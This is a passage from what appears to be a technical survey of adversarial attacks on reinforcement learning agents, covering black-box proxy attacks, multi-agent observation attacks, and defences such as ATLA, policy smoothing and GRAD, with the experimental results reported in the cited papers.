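| Rewards | Assessor | The discounted sum of later rewards | Usually needs a larger perturbation |
| None | Psychic | The next frame | Usually weaker, but about equal in Breakout |

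The psychic can work without data on actions or rewards because the frames show the results of the victim's actions. If the paddle in Breakout moves left between two frames, the victim chose left. So the psychic has to learn something about the victim's policy to predict the next frame. Little else moves unpredictably in Breakout, but in Seaquest the psychic also has to predict fish that the victim does not control.

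The adversary computes the perturbation by applying the fast gradient sign method, or a variant of it, to the proxy. The method needs a correct answer to move away from, and the adversary uses the proxy's own output. For the imitator, this means making the predicted action less likely. For the other two proxies, the output matches itself exactly, so the loss and its gradient would both be zero. Inkawhich and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant $c$ to the output. With a squared loss and an assessor output $V(s)$, this gives

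$$J=\tfrac12\big(V(s)-(V(s_0)+c)\big)^2,\qquad \nabla_s J\big|_{s=s_0}=-c\,\nabla_s V(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the unaltered observation. If $c$ is positive, the perturbation makes the situation look less valuable. The same calculation for the psychic shows that the perturbation makes the predicted next frame darker overall. Neither effect has a direct connection with choosing a bad action. The attacks work only to the extent that the proxy and the victim rely on the same parts of the image.

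Inkawhich and colleagues tested DQN and PPO victims on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Small random noise alone badly affected ordinary victims, so they trained the victims with noise before attacking them. The damage in the table is therefore unlikely to come from noise alone. They compared their attacks with perturbations from a retrained policy, not with a white-box attack. Huang and colleagues found that retrained policies give weaker attacks than the victim's own gradients, so even the imitator is probably weaker than a white-box attack.

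The adversary in these tests had limited access but plenty of data. The proxies trained for 2.5 million updates on batches of 64 examples, and the researchers refilled a store of 100,000 recorded steps after every 30 passes through it. This comes to about 5.3 million recorded steps in total.

An adversary that reads both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. It trains a version of the psychic to predict the next frame for each possible action, and uses the assessor to estimate the value of each predicted frame. It then applies the preference gap of Lin and colleagues to these estimates instead of the victim's Q-values. The imitator's probabilities would be a poor substitute because they show how predictable the victim is rather than how much the action matters.

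The timed attack did much more damage than attacks at random moments with the same imitator. It did less damage than an attack timed by the preference gap of a retrained policy, but that attack also used the retrained policy's gradients for the perturbation, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from timing.

### Predicting actions from recorded episodes

Zhao and colleagues also worked from recordings, but their proxy takes a sequence of past observations and actions and predicts up to ten future actions. They recorded 500 episodes for each game. The proxy predicted a DQN victim's next action correctly 93 per cent of the time in the pole-balancing task Cartpole, 86 per cent in Space Invaders and 97 per cent in Pong. For the next ten actions, the figures were 83, 82 and 97 per cent.

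Accurate prediction did not lead to an effective attack. On Cartpole, perturbations computed on the proxy changed the victim's action more often than random noise of the same size. But in all three games, they lowered the score only slightly more than noise did, if at all. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks on reinforcement learning should always be compared with random noise.

The results of Inkawhich and colleagues suggest one reason for this. Zhao and colleagues do not describe training their victims to tolerate noise. If ordinary policies already fail under small random noise, an adversarial perturbation cannot lower their performance much further. Zhao and colleagues also criticize earlier attacks on these grounds, but the criticism does not apply to PA-AD's white-box attack on Pong, which did far more damage than random noise of the same size.

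The attack also became weaker as an episode went on, because it pushed the victim into situations that were absent from the proxy's training data, which covered only normal play. Such recordings also give little information about which wrong action would be worst, because a well-trained victim rarely takes any of them. This limitation affects any proxy that learns only from passive recordings, however many there are.

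### A battery controller on the power grid

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) applied snooping to a simulated controller that charges and discharges a building's battery. The controller observes 31 quantities, including the weather, the price of electricity and the battery's charge. Without an attack, the building drew 0.88 times as much electricity from the grid as it did without the controller.

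An attack can change most of a controller's actions without doing much damage. A white-box attack changed about 99 per cent of the actions of a PPO controller with 20 possible actions, but consumption rose only to 0.91. Most of the changes made the battery charge or discharge slightly more or less than planned. The researchers therefore added a layer that reduces the network's output to two numbers, the highest score among the charging actions and the highest among the discharging actions. An attack on this layer tries to reverse the controller's decision. For a controller that outputs a single number $y$, the added layer outputs $y$ and $-y$.

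In the black-box version, the adversary trained an imitator on past observations and actions and added the same layer to it. With observations on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.05 had about the same effect on consumption as the white-box attack above. Eliminating the controller's benefit took a perturbation of about 0.13, though 0.05 or 0.06 was enough for two controllers with continuous actions. Random noise had no significant effect at any size up to 0.2, so the imitator provided useful information in this case.

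The attack was easier to notice when the attacker knew less about the victim. Broda-Milian and colleagues could detect attacks with a perturbation size above 0.03 by statistically comparing altered and unaltered observations. Training the controller against a learned adversary reduced the damage from snooping, but made the controller use more electricity when it wasn't under attack.

The observations include the battery's charge, so an adversary that sees it rise from one hour to the next can infer that the controller chose to charge. Hiding the action channel from an adversary that can read the observations would therefore provide little protection.

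### Imitating a whole team

AdapAM, the attack by Chen, Wang and colleagues in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, uses proxies to attack one team member at a time. It has three parts:

1. The adversary trains a proxy for each agent by generative adversarial imitation learning. A second network, the discriminator, tries to distinguish the proxy's observation–action pairs from the real agent's, and the proxy learns to produce pairs that it cannot distinguish.
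2. A selection policy looks at the state of the game, picks an agent, and then picks a harmful action for it. Its reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed.
3. Carlini and Wagner's method finds a small change to that agent's observation that makes the proxy take the harmful action. The adversary then applies the change to the real agent.

Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM in four StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. In a battle with eight marines on each side, an ordinary team won every game without an attack and none when AdapAM attacked at every step. The team won 32 per cent of its games against the white-box attack by Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, which targets one fixed agent, and 25 per cent against adversarial minority influence, which controls a fixed agent's actions. AdapAM did better without access to the team's parameters, apparently because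 it can choose a new agent at each step.

Random noise on every agent was again a strong attack. It reduced the marines' win rate to 6 per cent. In the two largest battles, teams won 16 and 23 per cent of their games under the noise, compared with 22 and 28 per cent under AdapAM. However, the noise was two to three times as large as AdapAM's perturbations, and a detector that looks for unusual actions found it much more easily.

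Chen and colleagues describe their setting as strictly black-box because the adversary never sees the networks. But the adversary trains the selection policy by repeatedly attacking the running team and observing the team's reward. They also assume that the adversary controls the environment during this stage and can override an agent's actions. An eavesdropper with only a log of past games could train the proxies but not the selection policy.

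### Making teammates disagree

If the adversary sees observations but no actions, it cannot imitate the agents directly. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou instead exploit cooperating agents' need for consistent information. StarCraft units, for example, often concentrate their fire on the weakest enemy, but they split it if each unit sees a different enemy as the weakest.

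Their Misalign attack trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from all the others, $o_{-i}$. The adversary then looks for perturbations, each within $\varepsilon$, that make this prediction as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i})-(o_i+\delta_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

Suppose two agents see a target at the same position, and $f$ has learned to predict one agent's observation by copying the other's. If the adversary shifts both observations by $+\varepsilon$, they are wrong but still match, so the error stays at zero. If it shifts one by $+\varepsilon$ and the other by $-\varepsilon$, they differ by $2\varepsilon$ and the error is $4\varepsilon^2$. The adversary therefore chooses shifts that make the observations disagree. To attack only part of the team, it picks the agents whose observations $f$ predicts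 best, since these contain the most shared information.

The Hadamard attack does not read the observations at all. The adversary knows only how many agents there are, how many numbers each observation contains and what range they can take. It gives each agent a pattern of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ that is at right angles to every other agent's pattern. For four agents with four numbers each, the patterns are the rows of

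$$\varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any two rows are orthogonal, which is meant to push each agent's view in an unrelated direction. Opposite directions would separate two agents further, but three directions cannot all be opposite to each other.

To build larger matrices, the adversary repeatedly arranges four copies of the current one in a square and reverses the signs in the bottom right copy. The side length is therefore always a power of two, and the attack leaves any numbers in the observation beyond that length unchanged. If an observation has 15 numbers, the attack alters eight.

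Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in a food-gathering game, six in a simulated warehouse and six in StarCraft. They compared the attacks with a white-box attack, an imitation attack and the most damaging of several kinds of random noise.

- In food gathering, at least one of the two new attacks matched or beat the imitation attack in six of the ten tasks.
- In the warehouse, they came close to the imitation attack in all but one task.
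- In StarCraft, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many perturbation sizes in five of the six battles, and in two it came close to the white-box attack.

The Hadamard attack consistently beat random noise in the warehouse but was hardly better than noise in three of the StarCraft battles. It did at least as well as Misalign in many tasks where each agent saw only its immediate surroundings. In these tasks, the agents' observations have less in common, so $f$ has less to learn from.

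The right angles may not explain why the Hadamard attack works. Two long random patterns of plus and minus signs are already nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or one eighth for $d=64$ numbers. This would explain the weak results in StarCraft but not the good ones in the warehouse, where the patterns were just as long. Another possible reason the attack works is that each agent receives the same offset at every step, whereas fresh noise partly averages out over time.

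Misalign needs little data. The main tests used observations from 5,000 steps, but 1,000 were often enough, and more data did not consistently help. The imitation attack it was compared with also had only 5,000 steps, about a thousandth of what Inkawhich and colleagues used to train their imitator. The comparison therefore shows that when recordings are scarce, observations alone can be as useful as observations with actions. With millions of steps, imitation might be clearly better.

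### Steering the victim towards chosen behaviour

An adversary may want something more specific than a low score, such as making a self-driving car slow down at one crossing to cause congestion. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) presents an attack of this kind that doesn't need the victim's parameters. Like SA-RL, it trains a policy that chooses the false observations.

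The adversary first demonstrates the desired behaviour a few times. A discriminator $D(s,a)$ learns to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the attacked victim rather than the demonstrations. The adversary's reward is $-\log D(s,a)$, which is about 0.1 when the estimated probability is 90 per cent and about 1.6 when it is 20 per cent. The adversary therefore learns to give the victim false observations that make its behaviour resemble the demonstrations. Yamabe and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of imitation methods, maximising a reward of this kind brings the victim's behaviour as close as possible to the desired behaviour.

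In the "no-box" setting, the adversary does not see the victim's actions, so the discriminator compares each state and the next one instead, much as the psychic infers actions from frames. The attack was still competitive with earlier ones that used the victim's parameters.

A "no-box" adversary has more access than the name suggests. During training, it repeatedly feeds false observations to the running victim and sees what happens next. A snooping adversary, which records observations and actions, sees more signals but may be worse off because it can't experiment. The permitted perturbation size also limits the no-box adversary. If no observation within that limit makes the car brake, the adversary can't learn to stop it at the crossing.

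Yamabe and colleagues also propose a defence that makes the victim less sensitive to changes in its observations, especially early in an episode, when their analysis shows that reducing sensitivity matters most. Compared with reducing sensitivity equally throughout the episode, this defence gave similar protection and improved performance on the victim's own task by 28.2 per cent.

### Knowing less is not the same as controlling less

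Most of these adversaries know little about the victim but have extensive control over what it observes.

| Attack | Preparation | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a retrained policy | Training in the environment | Every observation |
| Snooping | Passive recording | Every observation, or those at chosen steps |
| Action prediction | Passive recording | The current observation |
| AdapAM | Recording, then practice on the running team | One agent's observation at every step or some steps |
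| Misalign | Recording all agents' observations | The observations of all or some agents |
| Hadamard | None | The observations of all or some agents |
| Behaviour imitation | Practice on the running victim | Every observation |

The Hadamard adversary knows almost nothing about the victim, but in the main tests it could change every agent's input at every step. An attacker who had stolen the victim's parameters but could not reach its inputs could not carry out any of the attacks in the table. Keeping the network secret and protecting the sensors are therefore separate defences, and protecting the sensors matters more for these attacks.

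Whether an adversary can change observations without reading them depends on the channel. Broda-Milian and colleagues argue that anyone who can change a controller's observations can probably read them too, which would make snooping the least access a realistic adversary has. Andam and colleagues give the counterexample of an adversary who spoofs satellite navigation or laser sensors by sending a false signal without seeing the original measurement. However, such an adversary might find it hard to add a precise offset to each number in an observation, as the Hadamard attack requires.

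Attacking fewer steps might help an adversary that relies on recordings. Zhao and colleagues found that their proxy became less useful as the attack pushed the victim into unfamiliar situations. If the adversary attacks only occasionally, the victim has time to return to situations like those in the recordings, so the proxy's predictions should be more accurate at the next attack.

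## Whether a defence against one kind of attack works against another

Defenders seldom know which kind of attack they will face. Most defences prepare the victim for small changes to every observation. It follows from the definitions alone that only part of this protection carries over to other attacks.

### What the definitions imply

Suppose that no permitted perturbation changes the victim's choice in any state:

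$$\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)=\pi(\cdot\mid s)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } \tilde s\in B_\varepsilon(s).$$

If attacks of a given size cannot change the victim's action at any step, the victim behaves as if there were no attack, however many steps the adversary attacks. For any victim, allowing the adversary to attack more steps never makes its best attack less damaging. A proven minimum return under attacks on every step therefore also holds for attacks of the same size on fewer steps, including attacks computed on a proxy model.

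Few useful policies can fully meet the condition. On the small grid, with $\varepsilon$ equal to one cell, neighbouring cells would have to share an action, so the whole grid would have to share one. More generally, if an adversary can present any values as an observation, two situations that call for different actions must differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in some component. Otherwise the adversary could present the same false observation, halfway between them, in both situations.

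Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that a policy will do well against an opponent. A policy that always plays rock, whatever it observes, satisfies the condition for every $\varepsilon$ but loses every round to an opponent that plays paper. The condition covers only false observations, whereas an opponent changes the actual state, and the victim may act badly in the states that result.

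For teams, the result depends on what the adversary controls. If it alters members' observations by at most $\varepsilon$ and every member meets the condition, the team acts as usual. But an adversary that controls a member's actions bypasses that member's policy. In the crate example, it can make two robots push sideways regardless of their policies, and the third robot's robustness to small changes in its observations does not ensure that it will push back.

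The condition also does not cover changes larger than $\varepsilon$, such as the false images that SHIFT generates. An adversary that can attack only a few times has good reason to make such changes.

Preparing for attacks at every step can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose an agent can cross a narrow bridge for a return of 10 or take a detour for a return of 6. Attacks have no effect on the detour. One forced misstep on the bridge lowers the return by 1, but two in a row make the agent fall, for a return of −10. The detour is the better choice if the adversary attacks at every step. If the adversary can attack only once, the bridge still returns 9, so a policy trained only for attacks at every step gives up 3 points by taking the detour. The detour is also better against two attacks, so the defender needs some idea of $K$, the number of attacks the adversary can make.

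### Smoothness and training against a learned adversary

One common defence trains the policy to respond similarly to similar observations. Zhang and colleagues introduced a version of it in 2020 along with their model of the per-step attack. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L(\pi)+\lambda\sum_s\max_{\tilde s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big),$$

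where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The bound on lost value in the same paper depends on how far a perturbation can shift these probabilities, so the penalty targets the quantity that limits the damage.

Finding the maximum exactly is too hard for a large network. A gradient search finds one bad perturbation and may miss a worse one. Convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler upper and lower bounds. This gives an overestimate of the maximum that covers every permitted perturbation. The method is called SA-PPO when applied to PPO.

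Another defence, ATLA, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, alternates between training an SA-RL adversary against a frozen victim and training the victim to cope with the frozen adversary's false observations. The strongest version also uses the smoothness penalty and gives the victim a memory, which helps because a single false observation may not reveal the true state. Sun and colleagues replaced SA-RL with PA-AD, their director-and-actor attack, and called the result PA-ATLA.

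The table gives average scores in Ant with $\varepsilon=0.15$.

| Victim | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 5,366 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,496 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

SA-PPO looks fairly robust under the SA-RL attack, but its score falls to −1,296 under PA-AD. Both attacks use the same channel, the same steps and the same size limit, and differ only in that PA-AD finds more damaging perturbations. A high score under one attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness even to other attacks of the same kind, whereas a proof of robustness would cover every attack of that kind.

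PA-ATLA does much better under PA-AD, but it was trained against that attack. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under SA-RL, where ATLA scored 1,772. Smoothness also lowered scores in some tasks when there was no attack. In HalfCheetah, SA-PPO scored 3,632, about half the ordinary agent's 7,117, while PA-ATLA scored 6,289.

Only one test described so far measured whether such training also works against an adversary with limited knowledge. In that test, the training partly protected the battery controller of Broda-Milian and colleagues against snooping.

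### A guarantee for the whole episode

Some defences certify that the victim's action stays the same at each step. If this fails at even one step, the guarantee for the total reward may become useless or too hard to compute. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly and allow some actions to change. (This is not the Kumar group behind several of the threshold rules.)

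Their adversary has one budget $B$ for the whole episode. If $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$ and $\|\delta_t\|_2$ its length, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\le B.$$

The adversary can spread this budget over every step or concentrate it on a few. An attack that makes a perturbation of length $\ell$ at each of $K$ steps uses $\ell\sqrt K$ of the budget, so with the same budget, an adversary that attacks 4 steps instead of 100 can make each perturbation five times as long. This model therefore covers attacks that make larger changes at a few steps, provided the total stays within $B$.

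The defence, policy smoothing, works as follows:

1. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation, during training and afterwards.
2. The defender runs many episodes without an adversary and estimates the probability $p$ that the total reward reaches some target.
3. Under any attack within the budget, the probability of reaching the target is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

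where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If the agent reaches the target in 95 per cent of episodes, it still does so in at least 74 per cent when $B=\sigma$ and at least 36 per cent when $B=2\sigma$. Repeating the calculation for every possible target gives a lower limit on the average reward. More noise strengthens the guarantee but usually makes the task harder, which lowers $p$.

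The same idea was already known for image classifiers, but the proof does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning. The agent's actions can reveal the noise it drew earlier, which the adversary can use to choose its next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues proved that an adversary cannot break the bound by adapting in this way, because the worst case over all environments and policies is an adversary that spends its entire budget on the first observation. They also constructed a one-step game in which the loss equals the bound, so nobody can tighten the bound without assuming something about the environment. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later used optimisation to find a lower limit on the average reward directly.

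To test the defence, Kumar and colleagues built a timed attack. It considers only actions whose Q-value is well below that of the best action, picks the worst one it can force, and stops changing the observation as soon as the victim switches actions. In Cartpole and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, undefended agents scored lower under this attack than smoothed agents are guaranteed to score under any attack within the budget. An adapted attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the guarantee allows. It is unclear whether the guarantee is too pessimistic or the attack was too weak.

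The guarantee became useless in a full game of Pong because it allows for a worst case in which one perturbation can affect all later rewards. In Pong, a lost point barely affects the next point. To do the same average damage, an adversary needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of points, but the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same. The bound based on $D$, the largest loss from one attacked action, does account for the victim's recovery between attacks, but the defender has to know $D$.

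### Perturbations that change gradually

A per-step adversary can push a robot hard to the left at one step and hard to the right at the next. Wind rarely does this. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit, on how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next:

$$\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|\le\bar\varepsilon.$$

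They usually set $\bar\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/5$, so going from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other takes ten steps. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, the second limit has no effect.

This excludes the abrupt attacks that a small step budget encourages. A perturbation to a single observation, with clean observations before and after it, can be at most $\bar\varepsilon$ in size, a fifth of what the per-step adversary could use. A policy prepared only for gradual changes therefore has no guarantee against abrupt attacks.

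Every gradual attack is also a permitted per-step attack, so the best gradual attack cannot do more damage than the best per-step attack. In the experiments, however, gradual attacks sometimes did more damage. WocaR-PPO, a defence that estimates the worst case without training an adversary, lost more reward under gradual attacks, and its simulated robot tended to fall to one side. Liang and colleagues suggest that the additional limit on gradual attacks leaves the adversary fewer options to search. If so, the earlier attacks on WocaR-PPO were weaker than the per-step limit allowed, and the defence was less robust to per-step attacks than it had seemed.

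GRAD, the defence by Liang and colleagues, keeps a population of victims and a population of adversaries. It measures how each victim does against each adversary and finds an equilibrium mixture of each population. It then trains a new victim against adversaries drawn from the adversary mixture, trains a new adversary against victims drawn from the victim mixture, and adds both to the populations. This makes it harder for a victim to specialise against the latest adversary. Liang and colleagues proved that the process approaches an equilibrium if the task has a fixed length and a finite set of actions, and if each new policy is close to the best response. Their MuJoCo robots have continuous actions, so the proof does not cover the experiments.

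Each finished victim faced a new adversary trained from scratch against it, which is a stronger test than reusing old adversaries. Under gradual attacks on observations, GRAD's average reward was 45 per cent higher than that of the strongest earlier defence. When the adversary altered the simulated humanoid's actions instead, GRAD's advantage was 40 per cent for gradual attacks and 17 per cent for ordinary ones. GRAD also trained for longer (10 to 20 million steps, compared with 2 to 10 million for the ATLA defences), which may explain part of the difference.

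Liang and colleagues trained GRAD separately for attacks on observations, on actions and on both together, so these results do not show that protection carries over from observations to actions. The researchers did find that victims trained against deliberate changes to their actions coped better than victims with earlier defences when random actions replaced some of their choices.

### An opponent with partial control

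Robustness to opponents requires a different kind of training. Victims retrained against a single adversarial policy, as in Gleave and colleagues' work, tend to fail against the next one. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) offers a method with a guarantee and a more general model of the attack.

In their model, the adversary may control the other agent only part of the time, as a hijacker might when the agent resists. At each step, the agent follows the adversary's policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\kappa$ and its own ordinary policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ otherwise:

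$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)=(1-\kappa)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)+\kappa\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s).$$

With $\kappa=1$, this is the attack of Gleave and colleagues. A small $\kappa$ resembles a small step budget, but the adversary cannot ensure it has control at the critical moment.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack changes the victim's value by at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is $200\kappa$. The value itself is at most 10, so the bound is informative only when $\kappa$ is below 0.05. Partial control can also make an attack less noticeable. In simulated sumo, an attack with $\kappa=0.2$ changed what the victim observed much less than a full-control attack with the same win rate did.

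The defence is meant to find the victim policy with the best worst-case return. If the victim and the adversary learn at the same speed, they can end up cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors when each player responds to the other's last move. Liu and colleagues make the adversary learn much faster, so that it is always close to its best response before each small update to the victim.

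They proved that the victim's average robustness during training approaches the best achievable. The proof requires several conditions:

- Each policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. Neural networks are not covered.
- The defender knows $\kappa$ and the other agent's ordinary policy.
- Episodes start often enough in the states that matter. The proof uses the largest ratio between how often play visits a state and how often an episode starts there. In Go, every game starts from an empty board, so this ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.
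- The victim learns very slowly. To come within $\delta$ of the best worst-case return, its step size must be of order $\delta^8$ and the adversary's of order $\delta^4$. Ignoring constants, for $\delta=0.1$ the victim's steps are 10,000 times smaller.

Even when these conditions hold, the most robust policy may lose often, because some games give the adversary an advantage that no policy can remove.

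Liu and colleagues first tested the method on Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which they could compute the adversary's exact best response. They then trained neural networks to play simulated sumo and attacked the trained victims with new adversaries. At $\kappa$ values of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, these victims resisted better than victims trained at equal speeds or by self-play. They were also more robust when $\kappa$ in the attack differed from its value in training. None of the tests altered the victim's observations.

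### Observations, actions and environments in cooperative teams

The largest comparison across channels is by Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams for 18 tasks in robot-hand manipulation, quadrotor flight, traffic control and power-grid voltage control, using three training algorithms. They varied 15 training choices, such as learning rate and network type, one at a time.

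Each team faced 13 kinds of disturbance. Six altered the observations of either one agent or every agent, using random noise, a gradient attack or a learned attack. Six altered actions in a similar way, and one changed the environment, for example by altering an object's mass. Each disturbance had a test of robustness, the team's performance while the disturbance continued, and a test of resilience, its performance from the disturbed state once the disturbance had stopped. Together with one undisturbed test, these make 27 settings. Running each setting with 5 random seeds, 18 tasks and 34 configurations gives 82,620 experiments.

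Robustness to one kind of disturbance, whether of observations, actions or the environment, did not reliably predict robustness to another. Correlations between these three categories were significantly lower than correlations within them. Robustness when one agent was disturbed also poorly predicted robustness when every agent was disturbed. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests show only that the correlations were lower. Their comparison between one agent and all agents also changes both the number of agents disturbed and the limit on the disturbance, which was 0.2 for one agent and 0.1 for all.

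Most of these teams had no special defence, and their robustness varied with ordinary training choices, so the correlations do not directly show whether a defence against one kind of attack works against another. Li and colleagues cite two more direct cases. Teams trained with EIR-MAPPO to withstand disturbed actions remained vulnerable to disturbed observations. Teams trained with M3DDPG to withstand small disturbances to every agent failed under a large disturbance to one agent.

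The training algorithm may explain some of the pattern. MADDPG adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, and its teams withstood disturbed actions better. Teams trained with the other two algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO, withstood disturbed observations better.

Resilience matters most for short attacks, because it measures how well the team can recover afterwards. Resilience had little connection with robustness under severe disturbances. A team may perform steadily under constant noise and still fail when it starts from an unfamiliar state, so a test that adds noise at every step can miss this weakness.

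Some training choices helped generally. Choosing the best training settings for each task raised undisturbed performance by 53 per cent on average, robustness by 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent. The settings also improved teams trained with ERNIE, a method designed for robustness. Defences trained with different settings are therefore hard to compare.

### Leaving the victim something to learn

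Training against a very strong adversary can fail because the victim never succeeds and so gets no useful feedback. If the agent has to cross the bridge and the adversary makes it fall every time, more practice does not help. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the attack to the situation. They allow an attack in state $s$ after action $a$ only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve at least

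$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big),$$

where the two Q-values are the best achievable returns under the worst permitted attack and without an attack. If these are −10 and 10 and $\alpha=0.6$, the attack must leave a return of at least 2 within reach. The adversary can therefore make large changes on open ground but only small ones on the bridge.

A larger $\alpha$ also makes the agent less cautious. If the attack is as strong as this rule allows, the bridge in the earlier example is worth $-10+20\alpha$ and the detour 6, so the agent prefers the bridge when $\alpha$ is above 0.8. In a small grid world tested by Schott and colleagues, an agent using ordinary worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal, while one using their version with $\alpha=0.3$ reached the goal.

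The exact values are unavailable for neural networks, so Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return for each perturbation size, using a slowly updated copy of the victim as the reference policy. At each step, they find the largest size that satisfies the rule and draw the actual size from a distribution based on that maximum.

In tests of the method on HalfCheetah with gradient attacks on observations, agents trained at one fixed perturbation size did well near that size, but not when perturbations were much larger or much smaller. The training attack always used the full size $\varepsilon$, so the agents never had to cope with smaller perturbations, even though the limit permitted them. Their failure against smaller perturbations therefore doesn't contradict the earlier argument. This failure could be a serious weakness against an adversary that can attack only a few time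 steps, because most observations would then be clean.

Training with randomly chosen attack sizes worked over a wider range. The reward-preserving method with $\alpha=0.6$ did better still, both at every attack size tested and without an attack. These results come from one task with three random seeds. Schott and colleagues leave multi-agent attacks to future work.

### Which combinations have evidence

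The table shows how researchers tested the defences in these papers. For the first row, the tests are those of Sun and colleagues.

| Defence | Observation attacks at every step | Observation attacks at chosen steps | Attacks through another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, ATLA and PA-ATLA | Several attacks, including PA-AD | No test | No test |
| Policy smoothing | Guarantee within budget $B$ | Same guarantee, and a timed attack | No test |
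| GRAD | New adversary for each victim | No test | No test |
| Training at two speeds (Liu and colleagues) | No test | No test | New adversary for each victim |
| Reward-preserving training | Gradient attacks | No test | No test |

Researchers have mostly tested defences against attacks that come through other agents by attacking the same channel the defence protects. They tested the Go defences against new opponents, Wolfpack's defence against altered actions, and the message defences against false or missing messages.

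Two experiments would fill the largest gaps. The first is to freeze a PA-ATLA victim in a two-player game, train an opponent against it, and compare the result with that for an ordinary victim of equal skill. Gleave and colleagues' robot runner would be a suitable victim, because what it saw of its opponent made it fail. The second is to train a PA-AD adversary against one of Liu and colleagues' sumo wrestlers, first attacking at every step and then at only a few steps.
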